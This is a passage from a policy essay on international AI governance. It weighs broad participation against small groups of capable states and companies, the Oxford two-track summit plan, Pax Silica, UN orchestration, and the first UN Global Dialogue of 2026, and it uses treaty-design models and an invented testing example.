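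Another objection is that companies can take advantage of open sessions more easily than charities can. Alanoca and Okolo report that almost half of the speakers at the 2025 AI for Good summit came from technology companies. Opening more sessions to everyone could increase that share. Advocates of influence therefore ask for money and a defined role as well as access. At a May 2026 workshop with the Swiss government, participants from developing countries called travel funding and help with visas a prerequisite, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). Arnstein likewise found that partnership worked best when residents could pay their leaders and hire their own experts. Such support would reduce companies' advantage but not eliminate it, because companies would still control the systems under discussion.

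The most important objection for AI safety is delay. Large groups of governments already struggle to agree on strong texts, as a policy researcher told Euronews (2025) after the Paris summit, and giving more parties a veto could make this worse. The risk depends largely on what the veto covers. Van Geuns wants public boards to have a veto over applications of AI, which would slow deployment but not safety work. A veto over adopting a testing standard or an alert system, however, could delay protection that everyone needs. The OECD essay responds by separating decisions that require speed from those that only seem urgent to the people running a project. For instance, affected groups could help write the rules of an incident alert system in advance but have no role in approving each alert.

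Giving participants influence might also change what counts as safety. At the May workshop, human rights was the top priority in every regional group, and participants wanted attention to surveillance and to data centres' use of energy and water, as well as to frontier risks. This agenda overlaps with that of governments that want to use scarce negotiating time for joint tests of frontier models, although those governments may see it as a distraction. After the Geneva Dialogue, for example, five civil society coalitions asked for prohibitions or moratoria on AI that meaningfully enhances chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to their report for the Global Network Initiative.

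### Evidence of influence

Van Geuns would judge influence by whether participation shifted authority over decisions or led to material changes. Counts of participants or submissions cannot show this. The clearest evidence would be a traceable change between drafts, like the section that Philadelphia's residents rewrote. To find one, a researcher needs the drafts from before and after the consultation, the submissions and, preferably, the drafters' reasons for accepting or rejecting each request.

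A change that matches a group's request does not prove that the group had influence, since a powerful government may have asked for the same thing. The best test cases would be requests that only civil society made and that a government or company opposed. Researchers would also have to check the agenda, because a group can win every argument over wording after others have removed its main concern from discussion. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting just after the Geneva Dialogue asked for more transparency about how organisers shape the Dialogue's agenda and inputs.

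One national case comes near this standard. In 2025 the UK Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions of generative AI, in which more than 1,000 students gave their views over six weeks. Many stressed the importance of relationships with teachers. Davies reports that the discussions led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. His organisation, Connected by Data, worked on the project, so an outsider should check this by comparing the standards before and after. The students had no vote, but they were advising a department that could change the rules.

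## The case for small groups of capable states and companies

The British students were advising a department with power over schools. Few governments and companies have comparable power over frontier AI, so supporters of small groups conclude that those few should agree first. An agreement among them could cover most frontier development, and a small group can agree faster and on more issues than a large one. Other countries could join later, once the rules were working.

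### Who builds frontier AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) puts 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. China's share of notable AI models is larger. In 2025, American institutions produced 59, Chinese institutions 35, or about a third, and the rest of the world 13. Leaving China out of a group would therefore exclude a larger share of notable models than of computing power. American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to UN News (2026).

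Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025 and, as the panel points out, largely design the methods for evaluating their own systems. This is the main reason to include companies, since governments negotiating alone could easily write a test that misses what matters or that nobody can run.

The supply chain for AI chips is even more concentrated. The panel names three steps where one company has at least 80% of the world market: ASML in Europe makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in East Asia manufactures the chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs them. A few governments could therefore influence AI training far beyond their borders by attaching conditions to chip sales.

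### Why fewer parties may agree on more

Consensus becomes harder with every party added. If each government independently had a one-in-fifty chance of blocking a draft, ten governments would all accept it about 82% of the time, but 193 would do so only about 2% of the time. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because real governments influence one another and many would rather stay silent than block a text alone. But reluctant governments can also demand weaker wording in return for their consent.

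When every state must consent, an agreement can go no further than the least willing state will accept. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious program." Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, saw the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases as an example. He proposed limiting key climate agreements to the most important countries and giving them strong incentives not to defect. He also recommended using more nonbinding instruments, reviews and high-level conferences, which governments had used effectively in the North Sea.

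Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, studied the order in which agreements admit members. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with eleven states, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, that vote on a single pollution limit for all members. If all eleven vote by simple majority, the sixth state's preferred limit wins because it can beat any alternative. If only the five most willing states take part, the third state's much stricter limit wins. The founders can then admit other states that become willing to accept strict limits.

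Downs, Rocke and Barsoom choose members by their willingness to act, while Victor chooses them by their importance. The two rules produce the same group only if the most important states are also the most willing.

An agreement may also become shallower as it adds members. Bearce and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, argue that this happened to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization. They use models of trade between pairs of countries to test whether each body did less to promote trade among its members as membership rose. The parallel with AI is loose because a safety agreement could succeed without increasing trade or any other exchange between its members.

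### When members can accept different duties

Gilligan argues that the trade-off between breadth and depth comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. Suppose three states share a polluted body of water, and only two care much about cleaning it up. The reluctant state wants permission to keep polluting but gains nothing if the other two pollute more. An agreement can therefore set strict limits for the two committed states and a looser one for the third, and all three will be better off.

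He also shows that adding a reluctant state to a treaty can make the other members do more. In his numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2. A treaty among all five reduces the total from 6 units to about 2.2. The fifth state cuts its emissions by only a third, but this benefits the other four enough that they accept deeper cuts, to about 0.8 units between them. If they exclude the fifth state, the four emit almost 1.5 units between them, and the total is about 3.5.

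The result depends on a strong assumption in Gilligan's model, that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts. Otherwise the fifth state would stay out, because it could benefit from the others' cuts without making any. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation, since real treaties can usually take effect without some of the relevant states.

Some forms of AI cooperation work well when countries have different duties. In an incident alert system, a country without frontier developers might only have to name a contact to receive warnings, while a country with several would have to make them report incidents. Joint testing is harder to divide up because governments need similar methods to compare results. Gilligan accepts that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments can return when the purpose of an agreement is a single policy, as with Europe's common currency.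 He suggests that the European Union may have partly avoided the problem by letting members recognise one another's rules instead of making them identical. Governments could also recognise one another's AI tests if they trusted the testers.

Competition is another difficulty. A state in Gilligan's example does not mind if its neighbour has a looser limit, as long as the neighbour pollutes less than before. A government with an AI industry might strongly object to looser rules abroad, because strict testing could delay its companies while foreign rivals released their models. It might then accept demanding rules only if its competitors did too.

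### Five states and a testing rule

An invented example shows how these arguments fit together. Five states are negotiating a rule for testing frontier models, with strictness measured from 0 to 10. Each will accept a rule only up to a certain strictness. The table shows two ways frontier development might be distributed among them.

| State | Strictest rule it accepts | Share of development, case 1 | Share of development, case 2 |
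|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 40% | 5% |
| B | 8 | 25% | 15% |
| C | 7 | 15% | 15% |
| D | 4 | 15% | 25% |
| E | 2 | 5% | 40% |

If all five must agree on one rule, E's limit sets its strictness at 2. A, B and C could instead agree on a strictness of 7 by themselves. We can compare the options by multiplying each rule's strictness by the share of development it covers.

| Agreement | Score, case 1 | Score, case 2 |
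|---|---|---|
| All five at 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A, B, C and D at 4 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| A, B and C at 7 | 5.6 | 2.45 |
| A and B at 8 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| All five, each at its own limit | 7.35 | 4.5 |

In case 1, the three willing states cover 80% of development and score 5.6, almost three times the score of all five states under a common rule. In case 2, the same three states adopt the same rule but cover only 35% of development, and their score falls to 2.45. The whole difference comes from how much development the missing states account for, which matters more for a safety agreement than the number of states that join.

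A small group gains depth only if its members are willing to go further than the states they leave out, so choosing members for their importance alone is not enough either. In case 2, if the two largest developers, D and E, formed their own group, they would agree on strictness 2. Their agreement would cover 65% of development and score 1.3, which is worse than the agreement among all five.

The last row of the table reflects Gilligan's reply. If each state accepts its own limit whatever the others do, broad membership does better in both cases. If A refused to go beyond 4 while E remained at 2, much of this advantage would disappear.

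The score also assumes that a test twice as strict is worth twice as much, which may be wrong. If tests below strictness 5 missed the worst dangers, the agreement among all five at strictness 2 would be worth almost nothing. But if one untested model could cause a disaster, the score might be much too high for an agreement that covers 80% of development.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer resembled case 1 in one respect. Gilligan reports that it took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of world consumption of CFCs. He cites the treaty as evidence against exclusive clubs, because its members could adopt different limits and its founders did not seek to keep reluctant states out. Supporters of small groups can reply that the treaty began with a minority of the world's countries, which was enough because they included the main consumers.

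### When development moves outside the group

The scores so far assume that companies stay where they are, but some might leave if A, B and C adopt strictness 7 and no rule applies elsewhere. In case 1, about 51 percentage points of the world's frontier development would have to move before the group's score fell to the 2.0 that all five states could achieve together. In case 2, a shift of between six and seven points would be enough. A group that starts with a small share of development can therefore lose little of it before its advantage over the five-state agreement disappears.

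This can happen even if no company moves, since developers outside the group could grow faster by releasing models sooner. Different duties within a universal agreement create a similar risk, because a company could move from A, where the rule is 9, to E, where it is 2.

A small group can encourage outsiders to join by controlling something they need. Gilligan distinguishes benefits that members can withhold from outsiders, such as lower tariffs, from benefits that reach everyone, such as cleaner air. A safer frontier model benefits people in every country, so it gives governments little reason to join. Access to advanced chips, a large market or confidential test results would give them a stronger reason. Because the chip industry is concentrated, a group could use access to chips as pressure, but a country that expected to lose access would have a strong incentive to build its own supply.

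### The American objection and Pax Silica

By the panel's figures, a group without the United States could cover at most a quarter of the computing power in the largest known clusters. The US government's position therefore matters more than any other government's, and it opposes universal arrangements. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He had taken the same position at the UN the previous September, when he rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Axios (2025).

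Kratsios argued that AI governance should be local because it must serve the needs of particular people. He described some international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", and criticised the UN Global Dialogue for its "atmosphere of fear". Tanner and colleagues report that the United States attended the Dialogue's first session only at working level.

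Some of these objections apply only to large international bodies. A small group might give the United States more control and spare it a new bureaucracy. But Kratsios also argued that focusing policy on safety and speculative risks harms competition and isolates developing countries. That objection would also apply to a small safety group, so American opposition to the UN process is not evidence that the United States would join such a group.

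Pax Silica, the supply-chain coalition the United States launched in December 2025, shows what kind of group it prefers. The coalition began with seven signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026). They include the European Union, for which the Commission signed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

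The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models". Signatories intend to cooperate on investment security and to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". The declaration is nonbinding and contains no testing rules, incident alerts or limits on what developers may build. In a separate statement on AI, 35 countries committed to favouring pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

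Pax Silica supports the claim that small groups can move quickly. IANS's *AI security* (2026) reports that, about six months after the launch, the US government had announced a $50 million package for an AI logistics platform in Panama. Tanner and colleagues explain that the platform will speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. This is joint work with funding and named participants, but its purpose is trade and economic security.

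The coalition also has the kind of leverage a safety group would need. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, joined in June, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Members could in theory make access to advanced chips depend on safety tests. The obstacle is political, because the group's leading member would have to want such a condition.

Small membership does not guarantee deep cooperation in other forums either. The G7 invited executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to its June 2026 summit, where its leaders adopted nine declarations. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own reporting framework for AI, in their texts, even though their governments had updated it only weeks earlier.

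### Whether others can join later

Pax Silica grew from 7 to 25 signatories, which shows that a small group can expand quickly. It is weaker evidence that a demanding group can, because newcomers only had to accept a nonbinding declaration with few specific duties. A testing agreement at strictness 7 would require much more of them.

Late joiners also have to accept rules that others wrote, which was the complaint behind the UN tax convention. Founders could let new members vote on revisions, but reluctant newcomers could then vote to weaken the rules, which is the problem Downs, Rocke and Barsoom wanted to avoid. A workable compromise might let new members propose changes and vote on future duties, but require a large majority to relax existing ones.

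The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, whose work Chesterman discusses, sees a role for small, like-minded groups in settling norms that later become the basis for wider cooperation. Chesterman warns that this takes time the rest of the world may not have. Starting with a small group may therefore speed up the first agreement without shortening the wait until it covers everyone who matters.

### Who chooses the members

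Any small group needs a rule for deciding who belongs. Pax Silica leaves much of this to its members' judgement. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of it, told IANS that it would expand "in a way that we think makes sense for the group". This keeps the coalition flexible, but an excluded government has no way to learn what it must do to qualify. Published criteria would help. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) suggests national AI capability and jurisdiction over leading developers.

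Choosing members by capability would produce a different group from choosing them by trust. A group based on capability would have to include China, but Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes Pax Silica as a coalition of trusted partners meant to compete with China. Including China would make agreement harder, and its rivals would hesitate to share details of dangerous weaknesses. Leaving it out would exclude a third of the notable models of 2025, unless separate talks between Washington and Beijing covered them. Companies can also fill some of the gaps governments leave, as when American developers signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026 although their government did not.

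The fairness objection depends on what the group does. If members only impose duties on their own developers, people elsewhere gain some protection and lose little. If members use chips or market access to make outsiders comply, they govern countries that had no part in the decision. That pressure would make a small group effective beyond its borders, but it also makes the group's legitimacy hardest to defend. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers already describe Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain.

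### Entrenching incumbents

Companies that help write safety rules could shape them to their own advantage. If a mandatory test cost $5 million, it could ruin a start-up but would hardly affect the four largest American AI companies. Kratsios told the New Delhi audience that those four planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Established companies might also favour tests that resemble their existing procedures. The panel lists regulatory capture among the possible dangers of concentrated AI capacity.

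However, large companies do not necessarily welcome rules. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. This suggests they do not expect most rules to help them, though they may still support those they can shape.

A small group could limit the problem by applying costly tests only to models above a stated level of capability, whatever the size of the company. It could also require companies to supply information and comment on drafts without giving them a vote on the threshold. Governments would then need their own experts to check what the companies tell them. The panel reports that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid technological change, so even a group of rich states would have to pay for this expertise.

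### Open-weight models

A developer releases an open-weight model by publishing the numerical values (weights) the model learned in training, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The panel describes advantages: users can keep sensitive data in their own country, and the developer cannot cut off their access. But the developer can do almost nothing to prevent misuse after release, because others can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

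Open-weight models make any calculation based on shares of development less reliable. In case 1 of the example, state E accounts for only 5% of frontier development, so its absence hardly affects the score. But if a company in E published the weights of a dangerous model, people in all five states could use it within hours, and the strict tests in A, B and C would not stop them. To manage this risk, a small group would have to include the main developers of open-weight models, even those in states with little computing power.

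If universal membership produced only weak tests, a dangerous model could pass them and spread just as widely. A small group could have an advantage if its members develop the most capable models first, because joint testing could reveal a new danger before open-weight models reach the same level. Governments could use that time to repair vulnerable software or warn hospitals and banks, including those in countries outside the group. The amount of protection depends on how much time they have and whether members share their findings with outsiders soon enough.

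## The case for dividing the work between forums

Some reformers want to connect small groups with large forums instead of choosing between them. They argue that no single meeting can both hear everyone and decide quickly, so governments should listen in one forum, decide in another and leave testing to technical bodies. How well this works depends on what each forum passes on to the next.

### The Oxford two-track proposal

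The most detailed plan of this kind concerns the AI summits. Velasco and colleagues published it on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. They wanted to give an improvised series more structure without losing the political attention each host had brought.

Each summit would have two tracks. The core track would cover the governance of the most capable AI systems, including cross-border risks and differences between national rules. The wide track would cover how these systems could serve the public and affect society. Velasco and colleagues call these Track 1 and Track 2, unrelated to diplomats' use of the same names for official and unofficial talks. Any political declaration would come mainly from the core track.

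Countries could qualify for the core track through their AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, concentration of experts or regulation of AI. The memo suggests 16 members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Because the members would include both the United States and China, the group would cover enough AI development for any agreement among them to matter.

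The EU and its member states would hold six of the 16 seats, while Africa and Latin America would have none. Thirteen of the 28 participants that Britain invited to Bletchley, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, would lose their place in the main talks. Early in the memo, Velasco and colleagues mention geographical diversity as a possible factor, but they leave it out of their proposed criteria.

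Core members would also choose the hosts from among themselves, two years ahead. Countries would bid, and hosting would rotate between regions where possible. With the suggested membership, no country in Africa or Latin America would ever host.

The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate as a "troika", modeled on the European Union, where three successive presidencies share an 18-month agenda. A small permanent staff would keep records and contacts from one summit to the next. Between the annual summits, ministers and experts from the core group would hold a meeting to review new science, check progress on earlier commitments and prepare the next summit.

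The plan is clearer about who would take part in decisions than about how they would make them. It has no rule for adopting a core-track text, so members would not know whether a single objection could block one. A committee of core members would set the track's agenda, but hosts would keep "final authority over their summit's deliverables", so a host could drop a result the committee wanted.

The memo is also inconsistent about the role of companies. Its summary proposes adding leading AI companies to the core track, with observer status as a fallback if only countries can be members. A later chapter makes them observers from the start, and a table near the end includes them in "decision-making". This may reflect disagreement, since the memo notes that not all of its 30 authors, two of them from Google DeepMind, supported every recommendation. If the core track considered compulsory testing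 before release, the consensus rule would let a company with full membership block a test of its own product, while an observer could only argue against it. Observer status seems the better choice, because governments would still hear what the companies know.

### What governments have adopted

In July 2026 Velasco and colleagues published an update on the series. Participation had grown and governments had named hosts through 2028, but most of the proposed structure was still missing.

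| Recommendation from 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choose hosts two years ahead | Partly in place: roughly two years' notice for the 2028 summit, 16 months for 2027 |
| Three successive hosts coordinate | Partly in place: the 2027 and 2028 hosts will share the chair in 2027 |
| Core members agree on a multi-year agenda | Not in place: hosts still drive the agenda |
| A small permanent staff supports every host | Not in place: the secretariat remains ad hoc |
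| Separate core and wide tracks | Not in place: the update renews the proposal |
| Interim technical meetings | Not in place: the update renews the proposal |

The Swiss president announced at the New Delhi summit that Geneva would host in 2027 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*). The United Arab Emirates will co-chair that meeting before hosting the next one in 2028 (Aletihad, *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit*, 2026). This arrangement is the closest the series has come to a troika. Yet Switzerland is not among the memo's 16 suggested core members, so it could not have bid under the memo's rules. Its exclusion is awkward because Velasco and colleagues also recommend neutral venues that both the United States and China would be willing to attend.

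With an agreed multi-year agenda, the Swiss would have known which frontier questions they were inheriting. Instead, officials told a Global Network Initiative workshop in May 2026 that the format and scope of the 2027 Geneva summit were still open. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the summit's outcomes, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, but her post is for this summit only.

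Outsiders are trying to fill some of the gaps in the summits' record-keeping. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site proposes a central record of discussions, decisions and action points, because the summits have no central host institution. The nonprofit Partnership on AI promises in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track commitments from past and future summits. Although it can publish a list of broken commitments, it has no power to put them on the next host's agenda.

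The missing interim meetings matter more as the summits become less frequent. The gap between summits was six months from Bletchley to Seoul and will be 16 months from New Delhi to Geneva. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, warned the UN Dialogue in July 2026 that AI already advances from quarter to quarter and may soon do so from month to month. He said "there's a problem" if governance keeps to a yearly rhythm. His remarks are in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the second day.

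### Who decides about risks

Under the two-track plan, Barbados could use the wide track to discuss how AI might improve its schools, while 16 other members would decide how developers must test an agent that might attack Barbadian banks. Barbados could raise that danger in the wide track, which may discuss effects on society, but it would have no part in the decision on testing.

Velasco and colleagues warn that interim meetings could create a "two-tiered system", but the tracks themselves could do the same. They defend the tracks by arguing that poorer countries already discuss wider AI issues in global institutions, whose work the summits should not duplicate. The UN Dialogue has since made that argument more plausible by giving countries another place to speak. But speaking at the UN gives a country no influence over a core-track text unless the core members have to respond. Velasco and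 colleagues say that summit outcomes should address the needs of developing countries, but do not specify how those countries' views would reach the core track.

One remedy would be to publish each core-track draft, give other countries a month to comment and require a written reply to their comments. This would add weeks to the process without giving 193 governments a veto. However, it would still count only as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of participation.

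Governments could also divide the questions differently. Countries with laboratories and technical staff might decide how to test a model, while every country exposed to an accident could help decide who must receive a warning and how soon. Barbados has little to add about test design, but it knows better than the core members which of its officials can contact its banks at night.

### Orchestration and the UN

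Someone has to connect the forums, and reformers often suggest the UN, even though it cannot give orders to the others. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who also co-wrote the Oxford memo, use the term "orchestration" for this kind of indirect influence, in which an organisation with little power enlists willing intermediaries to change the behaviour of people or companies it cannot control directly. It convenes the intermediaries, endorses their work and helps them with money or expertise.

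Suppose the UN wanted AI developers to report serious incidents. It could convene the national safety institutes to agree on a reporting form, and the General Assembly could then endorse the form. A UN agency could train regulators in fifty countries to use it. Developers selling in those countries would then face the same request from each regulator, without any order from the UN. The method fails if the institutes do not want a common form, because their participation is voluntary and they can leave.

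At the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe, the speaker who compared the UN to an orchestra's conductor saw a similar role for it, working through its existing relationships with other institutions instead of creating new frameworks. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, called the Global Dialogue a "dialogue of dialogues", according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Co-chair Rein Tammsaar told ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, that without the UN there was "no place where all this would come together".

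The phrase also became the title of a session on the last afternoon in Geneva. Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, said there that the UN could be a reference point for the G7, the G20 and other processes with limited membership. The UN's universal membership suits it well to this part of orchestration.

Endorsement is harder for the UN. The co-chairs' summary, as published by UN Innovation Network, favours "greater coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives", but a government cannot use that to choose between two incompatible testing methods. If the UN made the choice, it would have to prefer one member's scheme to another's, and it could lose the neutrality that makes it a good convener.

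The UN also has little assistance to offer. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports that the Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff. Coordination inside the UN is also weak. UNESCO's Mariya Gabriel told the Geneva meeting that 66 UN entities ran 623 AI capacity-building initiatives, but only 87, about one in seven, involved more than one entity. Ryder acknowledged that making this work coherent was a challenge.

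The "Dialogue of Dialogues" session brought many proposals together but did little to assign them. The co-chairs of the four thematic groups had two minutes each to report, although one group alone had heard 43 speakers. The group on safe and trustworthy AI wanted shared evaluation methods, incident reporting and closer links between the UN's scientific panel and the safety institutes. Ryder said of the initiatives raised at the Dialogue, "These are things we have to put together", but did not say who would do it. When the moderator asked him what success would look like by May 2027, Ryder first mentioned maintaining the UN's position as a universal convener. A better measure for an orchestrator would be what other bodies had done differently.

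The Dialogue's short mandate is another weakness. Tanner and colleagues note that the General Assembly has authorised only one more meeting, while the scientific panel has a three-year term. Other organisations have little reason to plan around a coordinator that may not exist after May 2027.

### One framework with six annexes

Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University, want the UN to do more than coordinate. They propose a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single framework with six annexes:

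- a common way to evaluate frontier models
- a declaration on AI and the integrity of public information
- access to computing power, data and skills
- guidelines for governments' own use of AI
- ways to make national rules compatible
- options for coordinating existing institutions, such as a council or an observatory

The Oxford plan divides the work by participant, with a few governments deciding on frontier AI, while the New York plan divides it by subject and keeps every government involved in every part. Existing bodies would continue their specialised work, for example on technical standards, within a political framework that all UN members had negotiated.

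The process would take 24 months. Participants would spend the first six agreeing on its structure and the next 12 discussing the substance. In the last six, governments would negotiate a text and send it to the General Assembly. Companies, researchers and civil society could contribute at every stage, but governments would control the wording.

Annexes could keep a dispute over one subject from blocking agreement on another. For instance, a disagreement about election disinformation need not delay a framework for testing models. This works only if governments can adopt the annexes one at a time, but Camelli and de Mooij envisage sending the whole package to the General Assembly together.

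Splitting the package also has a disadvantage for poorer countries. If the annex on testing can pass without the annex on access, they can no longer agree to safety duties in exchange for computing power and training. Governments could link these two annexes and let the others proceed separately.

A larger problem is that the Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate. Camelli and de Mooij describe it as "non-negotiating" and advise governments to use that freedom for candid discussion, but their process ends in a negotiation, for which governments would need new authority. Even if the 24 months had begun when the General Assembly created the Dialogue in August 2025, they would end three months after its last authorised meeting.

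The proposal is also unclear about how binding the text would be. The annex on public information would set "enforceable expectations" for online platforms, but the first version of the Roadmap would present all six annexes as frameworks without binding obligations. Camelli and de Mooij argue that cooperation on climate change, migration and health advanced only once a single framework brought scattered efforts together. The climate record suggests that such a framework can organise negotiations without making its members do enough.

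### Overlap, forum shopping and unclear responsibility

Camelli and de Mooij count 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide as of November 2025. Every additional forum needs documents, staff and travel, which small governments can least afford. Overlap can still be useful. Chesterman discusses the argument that separate institutions can try different methods and learn from one another. If two safety institutes test a model independently and find the same flaw, governments have better evidence than one test would provide. But companies do more work, and their reports are harder to compare, when two forums design incident forms with different questions.

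Dividing the work also gives governments more opportunities for forum shopping, or taking an issue to the body most likely to give them the result they want. A government that opposed compulsory testing could tell the core track to wait for the UN because the matter affects everyone. At the UN, it could then argue that testing is a technical question for the safety institutes, and so never have to defend its opposition.

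Joining rival forums, as Kazakhstan did, does not prove that a government is forum shopping. Forum shopping can also help safety when one government blocks a text in a forum that requires consensus and the governments that support it take it to another forum. To prevent harmful forum shopping, governments would need to agree in advance which forum handles a question and where it goes if that forum misses its deadline.

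The hardest objection to answer is that nobody would be responsible for the whole. Chesterman suspects that in AI governance "neither the builders nor anyone else is holding the plans". Dividing the work by subject leaves gaps because one model can have many uses. According to Digital Watch, the UN Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI, yet armed forces can use the same general-purpose models as hospitals and banks. Chesterman cites the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of Claude as a sign that the boundaries between policy communities are blurring.

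Suppose a safety institute found a dangerous flaw in a model and told the other core members, but no warning reached a hospital in Namibia. The institute could say that its job was to test the model, the summit host that its declaration only encouraged alerts, and UN officials that they only convened the discussion. Each of them might be right. Someone would have to be responsible for every step from the test to the hospital, with the authority to demand an explanation when one failed.

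### A test in 2027

Forums already send each other material. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) suggested that the co-chairs' summary of ITU's own dialogue "could provide a valuable input" to the UN's dialogue. The OECD (2026) published its contribution a week before the Geneva meeting. Neither document shows that the recipients acted differently as a result. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told the Dialogue that public participation needs "clear docking points into institutions and power", and the work that one forum passes to another needs them too.

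The calendar for 2027 offers a good test, because the UN Dialogue meets in New York in May and the AI summit follows in Geneva in June. In July 2026 the Dialogue's safety group asked for evaluation methods that reflect different languages and cultures. A successful handover could turn this into safety tests of frontier models in twenty more languages:

1. The Dialogue's co-chairs send the summit a specific request, with a draft reaching the Swiss hosts well before May so that they can still change the agenda.
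2. Governments at the summit accept the request or publish their reasons for refusing.
3. If they accept, named safety institutes run the tests by a fixed date.
4. The institutes send the results to the countries where people speak those languages, and developers report what they have repaired.

A sentence in the summit declaration "welcoming" the Dialogue would be very weak evidence of a handover. New tests would be much stronger evidence, provided the institutes had not already planned them. A reasoned refusal would also have some value, because the countries that made the request would know who refused it and why.

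The core group's work also has to reach countries outside it. The safety institutes could test this with a drill in which one of them sends those countries a warning about a simulated flaw. If Namibia's duty officer received the warning within 24 hours and passed it to the country's hospitals, the drill would show that dividing the work can protect people who had no part in making the testing rules.

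## What the first UN Global Dialogue produced

Plans that rely on the UN, whether to include every country or to coordinate smaller forums, assume that its 193 members can agree on something specific. The Global Dialogue's Geneva session in July 2026 offers the first evidence on whether they can.

Participants had different ideas of what the meeting was for. India's minister of state for external affairs called it "a deciding forum", according to the United Nations transcript. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* more accurately describes it as a discussion forum that will produce nothing binding. Since the Geneva meeting had no power to adopt an agreement, the lack of one is only weak evidence against universal forums. The mandate that governments negotiated beforehand and the positions they took in Geneva are more useful evidence.

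### From the Global Digital Compact to Geneva

UN members promised a dialogue on AI governance in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. They began negotiating its terms in January 2025, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. They finished that August with resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

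That resolution is itself a specific agreement among all members. It asks the Assembly's president to appoint two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs must choose the main topics and write a summary. The resolution also limits each session to two days and schedules the first for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

The people responsible then carried out their tasks. The Assembly's president launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, as Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* records, and the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, became co-chairs. So the UN's members can agree on who must do what and by when, at least for the UN's own meetings. But this work fell to UN officials and two small diplomatic missions, and no government had to change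 how it treats AI developers. On substance, the same negotiators replaced a declaration with consultations. The UN's July 2025 draft would also have let companies and civil society endorse the declaration, but the final text omits this offer.

López and Tammsaar began six months of consultations in January 2026, organised partly by theme and region (IT-Online). Governments held their own consultations in parallel, according to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Tanner and colleagues count more than 1,500 written submissions. The co-chairs then combined the resolution's seven themes into four:

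- the opportunities and wider implications of AI
- gaps between countries, including capacity-building and open-source AI
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including compatibility between national rules
- human rights, including transparency, accountability and human oversight

The 43 speakers in the session on gaps between countries shared about three hours, or roughly four minutes each, which is enough time to state a position but not to negotiate one. Tammsaar had hoped the Dialogue would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference where governments signed the UN Charter. He and López released their summary on 8 September 2026, almost two years after the Compact.

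### How many people took part

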